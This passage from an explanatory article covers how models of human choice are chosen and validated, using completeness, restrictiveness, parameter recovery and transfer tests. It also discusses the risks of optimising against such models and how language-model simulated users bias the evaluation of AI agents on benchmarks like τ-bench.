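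In the gambling data, for example, the decision weights that Peterson's network learned exaggerated small probabilities much less than psychologists usually find. The researchers attribute this partly to the problems, which covered a far wider range than those in the classic experiments. Both curves depend on the problems people were given as well as on how people weigh probabilities. A network trained on choices about lottery tickets may learn a different curve from one trained on choices about insurance policies, even if the same people made all the choices.

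Centaur was trained on Psych-101, a dataset of choices that people made in experiments, mostly among a few options and with the rules written out. A designer who uses Centaur to predict what viewers will do at home at eleven at night assumes that they choose the same way people do in experiments. The predictions also can't reflect anything that the researchers left out when they turned the sessions into text, such as how long a person hesitated or how tired they were.

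Flexible models also share two problems with simpler ones. If the clip always came first, we can't separate a liking for clips from a habit of taking the first video, even with a neural network. And designers who use the model's predictions to decide what to show still rely on revealed preference.

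## How behavioural models are chosen and tested

Designers can use a neural network trained on recorded choices, a formula from economics or psychology, or a combination of a formula and machine learning. Some researchers have published their reasons for choosing a particular model, which include more than accuracy.

### Reasons for choosing a model

The Boltzmann rule, or logit, is popular partly because it is convenient. Train (2003), in *Logit*, attributes its popularity to a formula that gives the choice probabilities directly and is easy to interpret.

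Designers can also rule out models that can't answer their question. In 1970 transport planners mainly used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two districts from their size and the travel time between them. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that these models were of little use for predicting what would happen if a city rerouted a bus or built a railway, so he modelled each traveller's choice instead. He also admits that a model with no account of behaviour did not suit his training in economics.

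Researchers keep using some models because of precedent. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* argues that a research community can keep to a few working assumptions for decades even when other assumptions would predict better. Its example is research on risky choice, where most leading models are variants of prospect theory. An open competition can counter this, because the organisers rank entries by accuracy alone.

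*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a competition in which teams used data on 210 choices between lotteries to predict what people would do in 60 new ones. The winner gave a machine-learning algorithm the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST, along with measurements based on BEAST's parts. As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains, BEAST simulates 4,000 people who compare the lotteries' average payoffs and adjust for a few outcomes they imagine, with some noise added. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20.

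In the part of the competition that suited prospect theory best, BEAST predicted the next person's choice about as well as the average choice of 15 other people did. The best version of prospect theory predicted it only as well as the average choice of seven. This supports the complaint about precedent, although one of the organisers had helped to develop BEAST on problems of the same kind.

Plonsky and colleagues recommend combining theory with machine learning when data are limited. They also point out that decision-makers want reasons as well as predictions. The winning algorithm, which had 38 inputs, was hard to interpret, but its predictions correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's, so BEAST's mechanisms can explain most of them. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn against improving a model's fit with parameters that make no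 sense, such as a negative learning rate, which would mean that people value a slot machine less each time it pays out.

### From past data to new people

The weakest test of a model is whether it fits the data that designers used to build it. Wilson and Collins imagine a model with one parameter for every choice, each set to whatever the person chose. It fits perfectly but cannot predict what anyone will choose next.

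Designers can test a behavioural model by having it predict the choices of people left out of the training data. But those people usually faced the same options as everyone else, so a model can pass by describing the results without capturing what produced them. In an example from *General Social Agents* (2025), people decide how much money to give a stranger, and all of them give between 6 and 9. A language model told to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 will predict the left-out people's choices well, however the researchers split the data. Its success gives no reason to expect that it will predict what people contribute to a shared fund in a different game.

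### The noise ceiling

A score on held-back data is also hard to judge without knowing the best score possible. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be remarkable for predicting share prices but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, so no model given only the options can predict every choice. The best accuracy that the available information allows is called the noise ceiling.

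Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table. For each combination of inputs, such as a Friday evening with the documentary in first place, the table predicts the average of what people did in that situation. With enough data for every combination, no formula that uses the same inputs can do better. They then measure a model's completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

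The naive error comes from a simple rule, such as always forecasting 50 per cent. Suppose the video app's naive rule has an error of 0.25, its model has an error of 0.17, and the lookup table has an error of 0.15. The model's completeness is 0.08/0.10, or 80 per cent. A better formula could reduce the error by only another 0.02.

Completeness depends on the inputs as well as the model. If the designers start recording how tired the user is, and the best achievable error falls to 0.09, the same model is only 50 per cent complete.

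The measure helps researchers decide what to work on. Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory was 95 per cent complete at predicting how much a lottery is worth to people, so better predictions would require new information about the people or the situation. The best model they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete, which leaves plenty of room for a better theory. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a model of repeated play in a game that was about 30 per cent complete. Machine learning helped researchers notice that players' recent moves affected which kind of move they made next. With this added, the model predicted as well as the best algorithm.

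Completeness scores a theory using only its best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that also includes the other parameter values the theory allows, so a theory scores lower if many of them fit badly. This version may be more useful to a designer who has to choose parameters before collecting data.

### Could the model have fitted anything?

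A very flexible model can be nearly complete on almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes a measure called restrictiveness, which tests for this with invented data. Researchers generate many random patterns of behaviour that meet a few basic conditions, such as people never valuing a lottery less when a prize increases. They fit the model to each pattern and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the model can fit any of these patterns, and a score of 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

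Liang reports a score of 0.28 for a popular version of prospect theory on lotteries with two outcomes. The theory's high completeness on such lotteries is therefore weaker evidence for it than it seems. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) found in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* that fixing one of the theory's three parameters raised its restrictiveness from 0.12 to 0.58 and hardly affected its completeness. On this evidence, the version with two free parameters is the better theory, because it rules out much more and predicts almost as well.

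Researchers can also measure the restrictiveness of a system whose workings they can't write down. Fudenberg, Gao and You had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write programs to predict how people value lotteries. One version answered directly, while the other could first run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. Their completeness was almost identical, at 98.8 and 98.9 per cent, but restrictiveness was 0.33 for the direct version and 0.03 for the version that ran code, which could have fitted nearly any plausible pattern in other data. On the real data, both versions chose formulas from the same family as prospect theory every time, so the programs from the second version had structure despite its low restrictiveness. The researchers note that the language model may have seen these data in training.

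A model's restrictiveness depends on which patterns researchers count as plausible. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) shows that under some definitions, every model that data could refute gets the same score.

### Which models transfer better?

A harder test is to predict behaviour in a setting absent from the training data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues ran this test in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), using data on how 44 groups of people valued lotteries. They trained each model on some groups and tested it on another. They then divided the model's error by the lowest error that any of their methods could achieve when fitted to that group directly.

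Within a single group, machine-learning algorithms usually predicted slightly better than economic models. Across groups, the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Higher numbers mean worse transfer, so both models could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest did much worse when it failed.

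When the groups had all valued the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well. The random forest therefore transferred well to new people but less well to new lotteries. A likely reason is that prospect theory's formula still applies to a lottery unlike any in the data, while a random forest has few similar cases to average.

This is good evidence for using theory to extrapolate, but it comes from one kind of question and from algorithms that learned only from these data. Liang cites a similar finding about forecasts for programmes that pay families who meet certain conditions. Neither result settles how economic models compare with language models, which have already learned about many other situations.

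A model that predicts individual choices well in a new setting may still predict the overall outcome poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studied games in which the players were language models. Models fitted to one game consistently assigned higher probability to the players' choices in another than a model of optimal play did, but in some cases they were worse than that model at predicting what the group achieved.

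### Recovering known parameters

A model can predict well even if its parameters don't mean what its designers think they mean. Designers can check for this with a test called parameter recovery. They choose parameter values, simulate people's choices using those values, and see whether fitting the model to the simulated choices gives the same values back.

With this check, the designers of the video app would find that the choices depend only on the product of β and the gap between the utilities. If they simulated a user with a gap of 1 and a β of 1, they might estimate a gap of one third and a β of 3.

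Recovery may work only for some parameter values. Wilson and Collins simulated people who chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, and could recover β well only when it was between about 1 and 10. Above that range, the simulated people almost always choose the option they think is better, so raising β further hardly changes their choices.

Designers can use simulations to test whether they could identify the right model from their data. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) simulated data from several models of a decision task for 23 participants, the same number as in the real experiment. When the data came from the most complex model, a simpler one often fitted best. So if a simpler model fits the real data best, that is weak evidence that people lack the complex model's extra mechanism.

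The parameter recovery test comes before any claim about what a parameter means, but passing it provides no evidence about real people. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best case, because the simulated people follow the model exactly. Models with too many parameters often fail even this test. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that in such models, very different parameter values can produce similar predictions.

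### Predicting the effect of a change

Designers who plan to change something need a model that predicts the effects of the change. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, McFadden tested his model by forecasting the railway's share of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15 per cent. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

McFadden says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. A planner who used the model to estimate how much parking the stations needed could have been badly wrong, even though the forecast of the total was almost perfect.

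Fudenberg, Gao and You found a similar problem in simulated markets. They compared the plain Boltzmann rule with two more elaborate versions that allow some products to be closer substitutes than others. The elaborate versions matched market shares better, but were no better at predicting how sales would respond to a price change.

A stricter test of a behavioural model is to have designers use it to choose an intervention. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition in which people choose between two options 100 times. Contestants decide when each option will pay a reward, with exactly 25 rewards per option, and try to make people choose one option as often as possible. A model that predicts ordinary choices well may still be little help in designing such a schedule.

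The strongest test is a randomised trial of the whole system, because it compares outcomes for people who use the system and people who don't. But a system can succeed with a wrong model, as happened in the SAHELI trials, so a good result mainly supports using the system in the same way for similar people. A trial can also miss effects that appear later or that nobody measured. Because trials are expensive, designers usually need the weaker tests to decide which systems to trial.

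### Optimising against a model

A model that predicts accurately may still be unsafe to optimise against, because optimisation can move people into situations that the data did not cover. Suppose the app has sent users one, two or three reminders a week, and the true effect of n reminders on daily use is

extra minutes = 2.5n − 0.25n²

The designers fit a straight line to their data, which gives 1.86 extra minutes per reminder. Between one and three reminders, the line is never wrong by more than 0.4 minutes, so it would do well on held-back users. But a system that uses the line to maximise viewing will send as many reminders as it can. At 14 a week, the line predicts 26 extra minutes a day, but people would actually use the app for 14 minutes less than with no reminders. The best number is five, which adds about 6 minutes.

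When a system optimises by choosing the option with the highest estimate, it tends to choose one it has overestimated, even within the range of the data. Suppose 100 videos each have a 50 per cent chance of satisfying a user, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The system will choose the video with the largest overestimate, whose estimated chance will be about 63 per cent on average, although its true chance is 50 per cent.

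Liang describes an experiment in which researchers searched for a model's weak points. In the model, each player in a game expects the opponent to move at random and chooses the best reply. It had predicted people's choices very well in earlier experiments. The researchers trained an algorithm to recognise games where the model was likely to fail, used it to select new games, and had people play them. The model predicted people's choices in these games poorly. The algorithm was designed to find errors, but a system that maximises a predicted score will also find them if they make an option look better than it is.

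Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the system close to situations in the data, as preference training does when it penalises a language model for drifting from the reference model. However, the system may then miss better options further from those situations. Designers can also make changes gradually and collect new data at each step. If the app's designers tried five reminders a week, they would find that viewing rose by about 6 minutes instead of the 9 that the line predicts.

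### Planning without a trusted model

Before they try five reminders, the designers may have no good way to choose between the straight line and the curve, because the two nearly agree on all the data so far. They could still compare some plans under both models. Regret here is how far a plan falls short of the best of the three under the same model:

| Reminders a week | Extra minutes if the line is right | Extra minutes if the curve is right | Largest regret |
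|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 14 | 26 | −14 | 20 |

Sensitivity analysis means checking whether the best plan changes with the model. If the same plan were best under both models, the designers could use it without knowing which model was right, unless both models shared a mistake. Here the best plan is 14 reminders under the line and five under the curve. The designers now know that it matters which model is right, but they still don't know which plan to choose.

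The designers could instead give each model a probability and choose the plan with the best average result. If the models are equally likely, eight reminders is best, with an average gain of 9.5 minutes. But if the line has a probability above 62 per cent, 14 reminders is best. The decision then depends on probabilities that can barely be estimated from the data. Averaging also takes more computing, and it ignores any model that the designers haven't thought of.

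Worst-case planning doesn't require probabilities. Sending five reminders gives the best worst-case result, a gain of at least 6 minutes, but the designers give up 17 minutes if the line is right. Minimising the largest regret leads to eight reminders. Xu and colleagues minimised regret when planning ranger patrols because it is less conservative than planning for the worst case.

Regret is harder to compute because a new assumption about poachers can also change which patrol plan is best. Xu and colleagues handle this with two learning programs that play against each other. One searches for patrols with low regret, and the other for poacher behaviour that maximises their regret. The result still depends on the range of behaviour the designers allow. If the range is too narrow, it may exclude the true behaviour, and if it is too wide, the plan may be much less effective against real poachers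 because it also guards against behaviour that never occurs.

All these methods are easier to use with a model whose assumptions designers can change one at a time. In *Too human to model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026) use a thought experiment about building a simulation from language models to argue that such simulations can be too expressive, detailed and intractable to serve as models. For example, natural conversations don't fit a model's abstract time steps, and a researcher who intervenes to keep a conversation on track makes it less spontaneous. It can also be hard to tell why a pattern has emerged among the simulated people.

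Researchers can double the number that represents deterrence in the patrol model and see the effect. In a simulation where language models play the poachers, they might have to rewrite a prompt, which could change the poachers' behaviour in many other ways. This is a good argument against using such simulations to explain behaviour or to plan for the worst case. It is weaker if designers only want a forecast, since they can check it without understanding how the simulation produced it. *AI Behavioral Science* likewise holds that simulation and prediction need different kinds of validation.

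## Simulated people in the evaluation of AI systems

When designers test a new AI system on simulated users, usually generated by a language model, the behavioural model is part of the test rather than the system. Its errors can make a poor system look good.

### A language model plays the customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following a private instruction. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. According to the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

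The agent, another language model, doesn't see this instruction. It has the shop's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing records in a database. At each step it either uses a tool or writes to the customer. The simulator reads the agent's message along with the instruction and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's reply. When the customer's goal is met, the simulator writes a stop marker and a program calculates

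score = (1 if the database is now correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, otherwise 0)

In Mei Davis's case, the agent scores 1 only if it returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and told her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

For scoring to work, each task must have exactly one correct result. If an instruction left out the method of payment, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no such gaps. Such detailed instructions make scoring fast and objective, but they also remove many of the decisions a real customer makes during a conversation.

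The wording of the simulator's messages varies each time, so designers can repeat a task to see how reliable the agent is. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4o solved about 61 per cent of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its average chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was about 25 per cent.

The simulator determines when the customer reveals a fact, how the customer reacts to a mistake, and when the conversation ends. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the customer gives the order number straight away, and 60 per cent of the time if the agent has to find the order. If 80 per cent of simulated customers and 30 per cent of real ones give the number straight away, the agent's success rates are

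with simulated customers: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent

with real customers: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69 per cent

The test overstates the agent's success by 15 points, even though each simulated conversation could easily have happened.

### People take the simulator's place

Researchers can measure this gap by replacing the simulator with people and keeping everything else the same. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

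Their similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four compare how users write, how much information they give at once, how they ask for clarification and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the ratings it receives. For each habit, such as politeness, the score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49 + 15.3), or about 48.

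The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 80.2, on what appears to be the same index, for a simulator trained on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour.

The simulators were more cooperative than people. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same role, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

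The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable. The true gap could be larger, because the researchers used a language model to screen out people who had not played their part well, which may have removed some of the least cooperative participants. But people pretending to be customers may behave differently from customers with a real problem.

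Language models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55 per cent of the rating scale for human-likeness and by 18 per cent for overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

People often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score too. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those that scored 1. Either measure can be wrong. A customer, for example, may not notice that the agent charged the wrong card, or may count a refusal as a failure when the shop's rules required it. A more realistic simulator would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from how the test defines success.

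Asking a simulator to act more like a person can make it worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as they intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Calibration error

A simulator can get the average success rate right while being wrong about most tasks. To detect this, researchers sort tasks into levels of difficulty and compare the agent's success with people and with simulated users at each level:

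calibration error = sum over all levels of (share of the human conversations at that level) × |success with people − success with simulated users|

The vertical bars make every gap positive, so that overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out. Here is a small case with a third of the conversations at each level:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
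| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 20 points |

The calibration error is 20 points, although the average success rates are identical.

Chance alone pushes calibration error above zero because the gaps it measures can't cancel. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the error between groups of people was 8.1 points. With GPT-4o as the simulator, it was nearly as low, at 9.6 points, even though GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for its writing style. A simulator may therefore not need to write like a person to predict how often an agent will succeed.

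Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. They used only the shop tasks and kept GPT-4o as the agent while changing the simulator. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a 9-point gap between their results may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

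They then chose 18 tasks and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do four each. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. For participants aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, the error ranged from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India.

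Most of the difference in calibration error between the two American groups comes from the agent's lower success with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because the researchers had chosen the tasks so that simulated success averaged 50 per cent, this lower success alone puts the calibration error for these speakers at about 10.6 points or more, compared with a minimum of 0.6 for the other group. Chance explains much less, since with 70 to 80 conversations at each level it would give even a perfect simulator an error of 4 or 5 points.

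The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because all the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black. But the gap in success remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. A company that tested this agent only with simulated users would have missed the gap.

Testing with simulated users can also lead engineers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated users and 24.5 per cent of those with people. Failures with people more often began with the user, for example through a misunderstanding. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too little time helping the agent deal with confused customers.

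### When simulated success defines difficulty

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators inflate an agent's success. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulators can either understate or overstate it. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with real American users. On moderate tasks, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users and 39.0 per cent with real American users.

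The underestimate on the hardest tasks follows partly from how the researchers defined difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, and used the share of successful runs as both the difficulty level and the simulated success rate. The hardest tasks were those where all five runs had failed. Since a success rate can't be lower than zero, any error in the simulated rate for these tasks had to be an underestimate. Likewise, any error for tasks where all five runs had succeeded had to be an overestimate.

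A perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task, with simulated and real customers alike. It will fail all five simulated runs 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). When that happens, the task counts as one of the hardest, and the simulator seems to underestimate the agent's success rate by 30 points.

The size of this effect depends on how much the tasks differ. If their true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of 1/7 (14 per cent), and tasks with three successes average 4/7 (57 per cent). Luck would then explain about 14 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. The overestimate on moderate tasks is therefore better evidence of a fault in the simulator, though each level had only three tasks.

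The levels were also unstable. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and repeated the runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. A better design would sort the tasks using one set of runs and measure simulated success using another. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators, which reduces the effect of luck. But if the agent fails a task with every simulator, the comparison can still only show that simulation underestimates its success.

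The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both found that the agent did worse on average with people than with simulated users, by about 5 points among Seshadri and colleagues' American participants and by up to 14 points in Zhou and colleagues' study. The sizes of these gaps aren't comparable, because the studies used different agents, tasks and simulators.

### Simulators that leak and invent

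A simulator can also fail to follow its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven simulators on 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The tasks came from newer versions of τ-bench, which add banking and telephone support. In the telephone tasks, the simulated user also has tools, much as a real customer can change the settings on a phone (*MUA-RL*, 2025). For each task, a language model turned the simulator's instructions into about six criteria, and the simulator passed only if it met all of them.

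The agent's average success ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent depending on the simulator. In 24.4 per cent of the successful conversations, the simulator had broken at least one rule, most often by giving information too early. One simulator opened with the customer's name and phone number, although its instructions were to wait until the agent asked. Others invented events. One wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do so, and the agent got full marks even though the phone stayed in airplane mode.

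Leaks were the most common failure, with 480 cases, but the agent's success was only about 4 points lower on average when they occurred. When a simulator abandoned or changed the customer's goal, which happened 134 times, success was about 52 points lower. Leaks still changed what the test measured, because in successful conversations with a leak, the agent used about one fewer tool and so got the same score for less work.

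This finding complicates Zhou and colleagues' explanation that success is inflated partly because simulators volunteer information. GPT-5.5 seems to have succeeded about as often without that help, though a weaker agent might need it more.

Jain and Sandhu stress that they measured obedience, not realism. Real customers sometimes give their phone number before anyone asks, so a simulator that never did so would pass the test and still misrepresent them. The criteria also miss some errors. In the telephone tasks, a program could check whether the simulator had made the changes its role required. The simulator failed to make them in 54 conversations, but still met every criterion in 23 of those.

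### Customers who don't want to buy

Every simulated customer in τ-bench wants whatever its instructions specify. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, objects that this leaves out the most important decision in sales, whether to buy. Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

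Real customers who never bought showed resistance in 25.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 13.5 per cent for simulated ones. The simulator overestimated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 points, but eventual buyers' interest by only 0.09. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75 per cent of the time and real customers 45 per cent, so a company that relied on the simulator would overestimate how well its pitches worked.

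Chen's main evidence is that the simulator's errors differ between buyers and non-buyers, but a perfect simulator would show such a difference too. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of customers resist (scored 0) and never buy, while the other half consider the offer (scored 3) and later buy. A simulator that wrote each kind of message half the time would average 1.5. It would seem to overestimate non-buyers by 1.5 points and underestimate buyers by the same amount, only because it can't know who will buy.

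When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its average error fell to a fifth while the difference between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem. But one would also expect this result if the prompt had fixed most of the error and left the difference that even a perfect simulator would show. The original simulator's low resistance and exaggerated response to sales pitches are stronger evidence against it.

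### Training against a simulated user

Some developers also use simulators to train agents. The agent talks to a simulated user thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The simulator's mistakes are a greater risk here than in testing, because the agent can learn to depend on them. If the simulated user always gives the order number unprompted, the agent may not learn to ask for it.

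Direct evidence that such agents do worse with people is scarce. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), researchers trained an agent to find and move objects using a simulated user's answers. It completed 29 of 50 tasks with the simulator and 27 with a real person, a difference that could easily be chance. The person's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's 30.2, and the extra failures came mainly from short answers that didn't make clear which object the person meant.

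Tests that swap one simulated user for another give more reason for concern. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who explained everything, and the agents succeeded less often when users left things out. In one comparison, agents trained with less forthcoming users lost fewer points when users became less forthcoming, but only because they had scored lower with forthcoming users to begin with.

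The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that researchers usually use other language models, and rarely people, to judge simulators and the agents trained on them. An apparent improvement may then only mean closer agreement with the evaluator. Jain and Sandhu suggest training agents against more and less obedient simulators and comparing the results. Researchers would also have to test those agents with people to learn about real users.

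### Recommenders and circular tests

Designers of recommender systems use simulated users because past records contain only real users' reactions to what the old system showed them. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators accounted for 13.3 per cent of papers on recommenders with language-model agents in 2024 and 24.7 per cent in 2025.

Many of these simulators use an explicit choice model. In *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) give each simulated user a list of numbers representing their tastes, learned from real film ratings. Each film has a similar list, and how well the two lists match determines the film's utility for that user. The user picks from the recommended films by the Boltzmann rule, and a language model then turns the choice into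 a natural sentence.

The recommender in this simulation estimates users' tastes from their answers, using the same formulas that generated those answers. This is harmless for Ryu and colleagues' main purpose, which is to produce 100,000 conversations in which each user's answers fit a consistent set of tastes. But the simulation would be a poor test of how well the recommender infers real people's tastes.

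For example, suppose the video app's designers simulate a user who values the clip at 1 and the documentary at 0 and follows the Boltzmann rule. A recommender that assumes the same rule will estimate the utilities correctly, recommend the clip and raise the simulated user's utility. It would pass this test even if the real user chose clips on impulse and preferred documentaries on reflection, because the simulated user has no impulses. Like parameter recovery, the test can reveal a programming error, but it provides no evidence that people follow the Boltzmann rule.

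*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who can switch between a general recommender and a specialised one. The same list of tastes determines what people pick and how much they benefit, so nobody in the simulation chooses something they would be better off without. The simulation is still useful for comparing rules about who keeps a person's data after a switch, which would be hard to test on a live platform. In earlier work, the researchers saw similar patterns under several rules for when people switch. This suggests that the results depend less on the switching rule, but it doesn't test the assumption that people benefit from what they pick.

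More psychological detail doesn't remove the circularity. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated users changing levels of mental energy, emotional satisfaction and fit between the content and their self-image. To check these states, the researchers put real users' clicks through the simulator's own formulas and compared the results with the states of simulated users. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the simulator is consistent with itself. They also compared simulated behaviour with real records, which is a better test.

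Using a language model as the simulator can hide the circularity. If models from one family play the user, the agent and the judge, they may share unwritten assumptions, including that people are more rational than they are.

### Checks against people

An independent check compares a simulator with people on something its designers did not build into it. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a digital twin of each person repeat the tasks. The twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, which combines the share of predicted purchases that people actually made with the share of people's purchases that the twins predicted. But the twin and the person chose the same product in only about 2 per cent of cases.

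The high score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always predicted a purchase would also score 0.9 if 82 per cent of people had bought something. The twins may be good enough to find confusing parts of the shopping assistant, but not to forecast which products will sell.

Other checks focus on how simulated users write. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with the human side of 795 real conversations. Some simulators that a language-model judge rated as realistic used a range of words that didn't match people's, and changing the judge sometimes changed how the simulators ranked. The GPT-4o results also suggest that writing realistically is different from predicting an agent's success.

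When a simulated user and a person behave differently, the simulator may not be at fault. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, list other possible causes, such as a vague description of the user, unclear task instructions, and the way the person played the role. They recommend recording each simulated choice so that designers can look for the cause. They treat a single comparison with a person as a way to find problems, not as proof that the simulator works.

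### Cheap, repeatable and perhaps right about rankings

Simulation remains attractive despite these errors. The cheapest simulator that Jain and Sandhu considered reliable cost less than two cents per conversation, so simulating the user in 1,000 tasks, run 64 times each, would cost about 1,100 dollars. Designers can also repeat the same situation exactly, whereas a person who had already dealt with an agent seven times would know what to expect the eighth time. Live experiments have problems too, such as interference between users, and they expose real customers to a system that may not work.

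The best argument for using a biased simulator is that designers often need only a ranking. If a simulator adds 10 points to every agent's success rate, the best agent still comes first. Hathidara and colleagues cite the SimulatorArena study, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents. In other cases, designers may want to know only whether a change helps. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites one study in which a change in conditions affected people and their simulated twins by about the same amount.

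Rankings survive only if the bias is similar for every agent. Suppose a rival to the agent in the earlier example succeeds 84 per cent of the time when customers give the order number straight away, and 78 per cent when they don't:

| | With simulated customers | With real customers |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 84% | 69% |
| Rival | 83% | 80% |

The first agent scores slightly higher in the simulation, but the second agent does much better with real customers. The bias is larger for the first agent because that agent depends more on help from the customer. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues tested more than one agent with people, so their studies don't show whether τ-bench ranks agents correctly.

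Using several simulators can show that a result doesn't depend on one language model, but it would not rule out an error they share. Most of Zhou and colleagues' general-purpose simulators erred in the same direction.

### Many simulated trials and a few human ones

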